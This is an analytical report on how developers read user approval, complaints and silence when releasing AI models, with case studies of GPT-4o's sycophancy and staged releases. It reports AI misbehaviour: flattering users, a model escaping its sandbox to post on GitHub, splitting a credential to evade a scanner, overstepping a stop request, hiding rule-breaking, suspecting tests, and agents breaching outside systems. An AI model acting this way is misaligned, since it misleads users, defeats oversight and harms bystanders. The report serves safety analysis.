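Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users rated every tweet by whether they wanted to see others like it, without knowing which list it came from.

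Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked list. But users in the audit rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, a very small difference, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger and made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

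The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single period. Within those limits, the audit is good evidence that engagement can overstate how much people want the content they see, especially political content.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, because people may approve of a feed that is bad for how they treat each other. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what each user said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side, including ones hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

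What people accept also depends on the default. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that setting on. When it was already on, 35% left it on, so the setting appeared nearly fifty times as popular.

Companies can ask people whether they are satisfied or doing well, but the answers usually change too little for an ordinary test to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a feed typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Finding no significant change in well-being is therefore often weak evidence that a product did no harm.

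A test designed around a specific complaint is more likely to show whether the complaint is true. One platform at the 2024 workshop said it could reduce teenagers' reports of unwanted contact from strangers, even though raising their general well-being was very difficult.

### Selecting models that keep their users

AI companies also use A/B tests to choose between versions of their chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for these tests. If a company repeatedly keeps the changes that bring users back, it may end up with a model that is good at retaining people, even if nobody intended that.

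A more helpful model should retain users, but helpfulness is hard to improve, and there are easier ways to keep people coming back. A chatbot could flatter users, encourage them to become emotionally attached to it, offer another task at the end of every answer, or bluff when it doesn't know something so that they won't try a competitor. An A/B test that measures only return visits can't distinguish these behaviours from real help.

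The main reason for doubt is that each test exerts very little selection pressure, since it yields only one decision to keep or reject a change, whereas training adjusts a model using vast numbers of examples. Such tests had probably done little to shape chatbots by late 2025.

Small pressures can still add up over many tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical update randomly makes a chatbot about one point more or less flattering, and that changes in flattery correlate weakly (0.1) with changes in retention. If the company adopts only the updates that raise retention, flattery will increase by an average of about 0.04 points per test. After 100 tests, the expected increase is only 4 points, which random drift of about 7 points in either direction could easily hide. After 1,000 tests, the expected increase is 40 points, compared with random drift of about 22.

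The calculation assumes that the company never checks for flattery and that nothing else reduces it. A developer that tests each version for honesty and rejects the least honest ones could stop flattery from increasing. But it would have to act on those tests even when users like the new version, as many seemed to in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025.

Longer tests would help if people eventually got tired of flattery, as Facebook's users seem to have tired of clickbait. If they don't, a flattering model could still be ahead after six months.

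## GPT-4o: when user approval pointed the wrong way

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the trial liked the update, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it to everyone, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, and users protested until the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI and its employees have described much of what happened inside the company, so outsiders can compare what users thought with what the developer knew.

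### How thumbs-up ratings entered training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning. It works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers.
2. A set of reward signals scores each answer for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it.
3. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

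The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when that goes against the facts or their interests.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one:

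| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frank answer** | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| **Flattering answer** | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Training favours the frank answer under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though nobody at the company has asked for flattery.

OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the user hasn't seen a blunter answer and hasn't yet acted on the one they got.

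The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic only in combination, which separate tests couldn't have revealed.

### Why the trial missed the problem

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. The clear winner was a version that employees came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

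The A/B test measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn, so it was not an independent check on the training. A model trained to please users should do well in a test of whether it pleases them, even if it has become worse in other ways.

The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Flattery can harm a user even when nobody means harm. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

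That left what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Accounts of this check differ. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some of them were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. If managers heard the complaint about sycophancy, they had less excuse for overruling it.

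OpenAI had some reason to doubt the testers, who had helped create ChatGPT's existing voice and might have disliked a new one only because it was different. The company decided that positive results from users outweighed a few experts' impressions, and later said this "was the wrong call". The experts had noticed something the trial didn't measure, though one case can't show that expert impressions are usually better than trials.

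### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Thursday 24 April** | OpenAI began releasing the update. |
| **Friday 25 April** | The release was complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". |
| **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April** | Users complained of flattery while OpenAI monitored early use. On Sunday it decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. |
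| **Monday 28 April** | OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. |
| **Friday 2 May** | OpenAI published its explanation of what had gone wrong. |

Users complained about a fault that anyone with an account could check by asking ChatGPT about a bad idea. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In its own review, OpenAI also found more serious behaviour. The model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

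It's hard to say how much the complaints contributed to the withdrawal, because OpenAI was also watching usage and other internal signals. But the testers' concerns hadn't stopped the launch, and the company reversed itself after only two days of public criticism, so the complaints probably at least sped up the decision.

Nobody has established why trial users liked a model that the public ridiculed. Trial users were mostly judging answers to their own questions, whereas people on social media were trying to provoke bad answers and sharing the worst ones. Flattery may become more annoying with repetition. It is also possible that the people who complained were unusual and most users would have gone on liking HH. Even if few people minded, the complaint would still have been correct, because it was about what the model did.

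The rollback left part of the problem in place. After the public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the most conspicuously sycophantic version and restored one from late March, known internally as GG. GG was less conspicuously sycophantic, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

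OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch. These volunteers may resemble the vocal people who caught the fault in HH, though they aren't typical users.

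### Reported, alleged and established harm

The earliest warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Ordinary measures would have counted the writers as very satisfied customers.

Reporters at the Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one of the less severe cases, ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

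These reports show that crises happened during the conversations, but not how often ChatGPT caused one. Some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. HH can't explain most of the reported harm, because it was available for only about four days. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out, and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

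OpenAI has published one estimate of the scale. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show whether ChatGPT made people ill or they were already ill when they used it.

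A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a similar weakness. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 other people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the link doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful. Still, a company that judged success by daily visits would have counted heavy use by some of its worst-off users as a success.

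Raine's parents were among the first to sue, and many others have followed. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including theirs, to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December.

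Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The history of HH supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI chose a flattering update partly because users liked it. It doesn't establish whether the company wanted a flattering model.

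The court rulings described in these reports so far are procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge declined to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). That ruling lets the family try to prove its claim, but it isn't a finding that ChatGPT caused the deaths. The model's behaviour, which OpenAI has admitted, is still the best-established fact. We don't know how many people that behaviour injured.

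### The protest to bring GPT-4o back

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The protesters wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which was more dangerous in at least this respect.

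Lai and a second researcher read all 1,482 posts collected under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, for instance because the writer had built a working routine around it, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. About a third expressed at least one of the two. One person used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Another wrote that the model "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Some users had named their chatbot and believed that the character could not survive on a different model.

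Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). They weren't clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai bases the argument about the removal of choice mainly on the difference in demands.

That is fairly weak evidence. The rise was steepest among posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those, and 16 of them made demands about rights. Complaining about a lost choice is also similar to demanding a right to choose, so it isn't surprising that the two appeared together.

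The posts also cannot show how many users wanted GPT-4o back. The 381 accounts posted about four times each, and nearly everyone using a hashtag like #Keep4o presumably had strong feelings. The sample covered only nine days, and people on X may exaggerate their grief or anger because they are writing for an audience.

The reaction differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users are more inclined to describe themselves through their relationships.

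A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but culture is only one possible explanation. The Japanese and English posts may have come from different kinds of people, or from people who used ChatGPT for different purposes. Naito was the only human who sorted the posts, with GPT-5 as a second rater, and settled the 27 disagreements between them. Many of those involved sarcasm or memes, which were more common in English. Even so, a company that read only English posts would probably have underestimated how attached its Japanese users were.

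#### What the protesters lost

The protesters' losses were real, even if nobody has measured them. Someone who had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o had to start again without warning. GPT-5's better performance in a mental health crisis did not help a novelist who found its prose worse, and the novelist was a better judge of the prose than OpenAI.

The loss of comfort matters too. Some people said GPT-4o had helped them through depression or anxiety, and some of them may well have been right. The comfort may also have come from the same habit of agreement that made the model dangerous for others, or it may have left the person more isolated in the long run. Readers can't tell from a post on X which of these are true. But suddenly removing someone's main source of comfort can hurt them even if they would have been better off never relying on it.

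Paying customers lost the ability to choose their model. OpenAI could have avoided much of this by announcing a date for the change and running the two models side by side for a while, as Naito recommends. Lai suggests archives of old conversations, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

Even after GPT-4o came back, OpenAI felt pressure to make its newer model more appealing. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal, given in a linked memo, was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers also gained a choice of personalities.

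OpenAI retired GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts in February 2026, so the protest had kept it available for about six more months.

### How people rate flattering advice

HH's success in the trial matters more to other developers if people generally prefer flattering advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do and how such advice affects them. The study began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers had behaved badly, but the 11 AI models tested sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

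The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI response that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, and told participants this only afterwards.

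| Average rating from people who got the flattering AI, compared with the rest | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +62% | +25% |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −28% | −10% |
| **Quality of the AI's responses** | +9% | +9% |
| **Trust in the AI's ability** | +6% | +8% |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | +13% | +13% |

People who received flattery were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, yet they thought they had received better advice. They were also about as likely as the others to describe the AI as objective or fair, so a satisfaction survey would miss flattery that users didn't recognise.

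Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so this is strong evidence that agreement raises ratings. The evidence of harm is weaker. The comparison chatbot was disapproving rather than neutral, so part of the difference may come from people who accepted blame because a machine had criticised them. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people who felt justified afterwards may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't check later whether anyone had apologised or lost a friend.

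### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using software that kept the text private. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They looked for three risks, which they called "disempowerment potential". A user might come to believe something false, let Claude make a moral judgment for them, or let it decide or act for them in ways that didn't fit their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

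The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be fully explained by people rating relationship advice more generously than coding help.

Users still gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief, but they gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or taken on moral judgments that weren't their own.

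Examples from the larger set of conversations suggest why. In about 50 cases, Claude had written or coached messages that users sent to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many users immediately regretted sending them. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most still believed the theory.

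The low ratings partly follow from the method, because the software often identified this kind of damage by looking for regret. People who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the results fit the experiments by Cheng and colleagues well. Users may reward a chatbot for a falsehood they have accepted, even though they seem able to penalise it for harm they notice.

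Removing thumbs-up data from training may not solve this. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit this behaviour from a chatbot, it sometimes scored the riskier response higher, so it didn't reliably discourage the behaviour.

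### How much weight each reaction deserved

If flattery makes people like a model more, success in a user trial is slight evidence that the model is sycophantic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of proposed updates make a model much more flattering, and that 70% of these win their trial, compared with 50% of the other updates. Of 1,000 proposals, 70 flattering ones and 450 others would win. The chance that a winner is flattering would then be 70 in 520, or about 13%, up from 10% before the trial. The trial may still show that the winner is more useful in other ways.

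The public complaint about HH was much better evidence because it described specific behaviour that anyone could reproduce. Complaining worked in this case because people could see the fault and make fun of it. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but users who found its agreement comforting had little reason to complain.

The August protest was good evidence that removing GPT-4o would hurt some people, but it was not evidence that keeping the model was safe, because people protest at losing something they depend on whether or not the dependence is good for them. Flattery probably strengthens attachment, so a sycophantic model may attract more defenders than an honest one.

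A model also gains more of those defenders over time. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days, before many people could have come to rely on it, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months when the company first tried to remove it.

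## Using user reaction as evidence at each stage of an AI release

Developers release models in stages partly to find faults before many people depend on a model, as many came to depend on GPT-4o. A fault is easy to fix while only a few thousand people have the model, provided the developer is monitoring something that reveals it. User reaction reveals some kinds of fault early but hardly reveals others at all.

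### The case for learning from use

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes. It published only the smallest at first because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three over the next nine months, using what it learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones.

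OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but very few had explicit plans. OpenAI thought press coverage of the launch had caused the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The lack of observed misuse helped persuade the company to release the largest version. But Solaiman and colleagues warned that they couldn't rule out misuse, because governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe than people posting on forums.

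OpenAI later decided that it had been too cautious. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that its old view of AI led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" with systems like GPT-2. OpenAI had expected one sudden leap to world-changing AI, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The argument is strongest when the next model fails in much the same ways as the last, and weaker when the next model can do something new.

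OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which OpenAI's staff began using that year. On one task, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on the public site GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential in two to get it past the scanner. Earlier models had given up when something blocked them, and OpenAI's tests had missed the new behaviour.

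OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and everything they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the fix worked, because OpenAI checked the safeguards against the kind of incident it had designed them for.

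By 2026 the leading developers usually gave their most capable models to selected organisations first, mainly because the models were so good at finding security flaws in software. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners and, it announced, to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with more safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, with paying customers due to get it within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders about two weeks before subscribers and businesses got it in November (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

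Some models stay in limited release. When Claude Fable 5.1 became generally available, Anthropic restricted its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

These gaps are too short to study some effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Experts can find many security faults in two weeks, but nobody can learn in that time whether a model makes people dependent on it.

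### Collingridge's dilemma

The historian of science David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, that while a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of control as "costly and slow" by the time the harms are apparent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces both problems to the way technologies spread. Many effects become evident only after a technology has become part of social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Leaded petrol is a very close example of this pattern.

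Staged release is close to the remedy Collingridge recommended. According to Genus and Stirling, he preferred technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and he wanted society to keep alternatives available. A model that runs on its developer's own computers seems to be this kind of technology. For example, OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o after deciding to withdraw the update that made its replies flattering.

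But switching a model off doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made, but other people had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries in a public contest drew on it. That leak did little damage, but leaked medical records would be just as hard to recall. Developers also can't withdraw a model once outsiders have its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, offering it only on hosted computers at first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

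Collingridge also worried about who supplies the evidence. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the dominance of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe" problem, after Robert Kehoe, the leaded petrol company's investigator, whose later findings led to a mistaken safety limit for lead. AI has a version of this problem because most of what the public knows about a model's behaviour before release comes from the company that wants to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published embarrassing details, which makes their accounts more credible, but outsiders can't see what they left out.

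*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) argues that independent evidence often comes too late. A University of Cambridge account of the paper describes a cycle in which companies release products to millions of people and leave much of the safety research to universities and charities, which have little money or access to data. A study may be out of date before it is finished. The companies then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act, and governments have no strong case for forcing them to.

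Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harm, as drivers already report car crashes. They also propose a "minimum viable evidence" rule, under which a panel would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy. Less evidence would be needed if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests.

Lower standards of evidence will produce more false alarms, but each should do less damage under this rule, because an alarm would lead to a test of a remedy instead of a ban. A more basic weakness is that the registries would collect reports from people who believe a product harmed them, with no count of those it left unharmed. They would also miss people who can't see the harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* gives the example of customers who pay more for a service without knowing that others pay less. A registry would therefore be useful for finding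 complaints worth testing, but a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is.

### Which harms users would notice

Whether a developer can wait for complaints depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Example | What users are likely to do | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common and visible** | The model invents facts in ordinary answers | Complain within days | Testers who reproduce the fault |
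| **Rare** | An agent deletes someone's files | Complain only once many people have the model | Monitoring, and attempts to provoke the fault |
| **Delayed** | People lose a skill they have stopped practising | Stay quiet during the trial | Comparison groups followed for months or years |
| **Enjoyed by the user** | The model flatters someone into a bad decision | Give a high rating | Tests that don't depend on ratings |
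| **Falling on bystanders** | An agent enters someone else's computer system | Not know that it happened | Records of what the model did, and reports from outsiders |

AI agents, which take actions on computers instead of only answering questions, have made the last kind more common. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

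Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Neither model's user ratings would have pointed to these incidents. The Australian government couldn't complain for about three months because it didn't know about the problem.

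### What a trial with no victims rules out

Suppose a harm strikes 1 user in 50,000 during a month's use, and a developer runs a month-long trial with 10,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial comes to harm is:

**(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 82%**

If the developer then releases the model to 500 million people, harm at the same rate will affect 10,000 of them in the first month.

A clean trial does rule out high rates of harm. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a trial of this size would see no cases only about 5% of the time. Statisticians use this as a shortcut called the rule of three:

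**after no cases among *n* people, the rate is probably below 3/*n***

"Probably" here means with 95% confidence. But a model that harms 3 in 10,000 people would harm 150,000 out of 500 million, so the trial can't show whether a model will harm nobody or tens of thousands.

A trial with no cases of a rare harm should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the harm exists. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a 1-in-50,000 harm and a 90% chance of no harm, the trial would lower the 10% only to 8.3%.

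A trial would need about 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one victim. If only one victim in ten recognises the harm and reports it, the trial would need 1.5 million people for the same chance of receiving a report.

Some harms are even harder to count because they resemble things that happen anyway. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the conversations of 7 in 10,000 ChatGPT users. Suppose a new model caused one extra case in every 50,000 users. The rate would rise from 7.0 to 7.2 in 10,000, and a randomised trial would need about 28 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers can't run a trial that large before a release, but they can look for the mechanism, for example by giving the model conversations in which a person shows signs of delusion and checking whether it encourages the delusion.

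### A guide to the four stages

User reaction means different things at different stages, partly because the users are different people:

| Stage | What approval supports | What a complaint supports | What silence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | The model is useful for skilled work | A specific fault, often from someone who can diagnose it | Very little about rare or hidden misbehaviour |
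| **Small trial** | Users like it for as long as the trial lasts | A fault worth trying to reproduce, even if ratings are good | There is no common, visible, immediate harm |
| **Limited release** | It suits the selected group's work | A fault that experts have found in real use | Little about other people or other uses |
| **General release** | People want it, or can't easily leave | Rare faults, if someone checks the details | Immediate, visible harm is uncommon |

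#### Internal use

Anthropic's staff liked Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it was so reliable that they used it widely, often giving it more access and less supervision than earlier models. Over the same period, they observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material that an employee had wanted to keep private.

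Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first for this purpose, and the model passed. The company's automated tests couldn't imitate long sessions on networked computers well, so it didn't know how risky the early versions were when staff began using them.

Staff approval may have added to the danger. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on much more dangerous climbs. People who like a tool and rarely see it fail have good reason to supervise it less, so they are less likely to notice when it does fail.

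Staff are even less likely to notice a failure if the model hides it. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At that rate, a lack of reports from staff would not have been evidence that the behavior was absent.

Developers therefore need records of whole sessions and a separate system to search them. They can also test a new model on past tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model. This is useful evidence about fairly common faults, but a simulation of that size has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million tasks.

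Models may also behave better when they detect a test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

One confirmed case of a model getting around a restriction, or hiding what it did, should be enough to suspend that kind of use. Waiting for several cases is risky because internal use can harm outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its controls. Before resuming that use, a developer should test the fix on both the original incident and situations the fix's designers haven't seen.

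#### Small trial

A small trial is a good way to find out whether ordinary people can use a model and like it, but its results shouldn't overrule someone who has found a specific fault. OpenAI learned this from the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which trial users approved of but expert testers had doubts about. A complaint that testers can reproduce should count for more than a good average rating, because the people who gave the rating may never have run into the fault or may have enjoyed it.

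Trials should include tests that the model hasn't been trained to pass, and researchers should contact participants who stopped using it. They also need to check what people are using the model for. In its 2025 review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test designed around the previous year's uses could easily have missed this change.

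The developer should end the trial if the model fails a safety or honesty test, however good the ratings are. Stopping at this stage disrupts few people, since everyone else is still using the old version and few participants have had time to depend on the new one. If the developer is worried about harm that takes months to appear, it should keep some of the trial groups running after the wider release instead of relying on two weeks without complaints.

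#### Limited release

The users selected for a limited release are usually experts with a professional reason to look for faults, so their complaints deserve a lot of weight. Their approval comes closer than most to meeting the conditions for Starr's argument to work, because they know the risks and can refuse the model. But the harm may fall on someone else, such as a hospital that a security company's copy of the model attacks by mistake.

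The developer also chooses these users and can revoke their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that publishing unflattering results might seem to put auditors' early access at risk. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. This would make silence from early users more informative and could bring in people whose uses the developer hadn't thought of.

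User reaction doesn't help developers find deliberate misuse, because a criminal who gets good advice on breaking into a bank will be satisfied with the model. Developers have to hire people to attack their safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. There are other safeguards for requests the model doesn't refuse, but the remaining 8.5% is a good reason to test those too.

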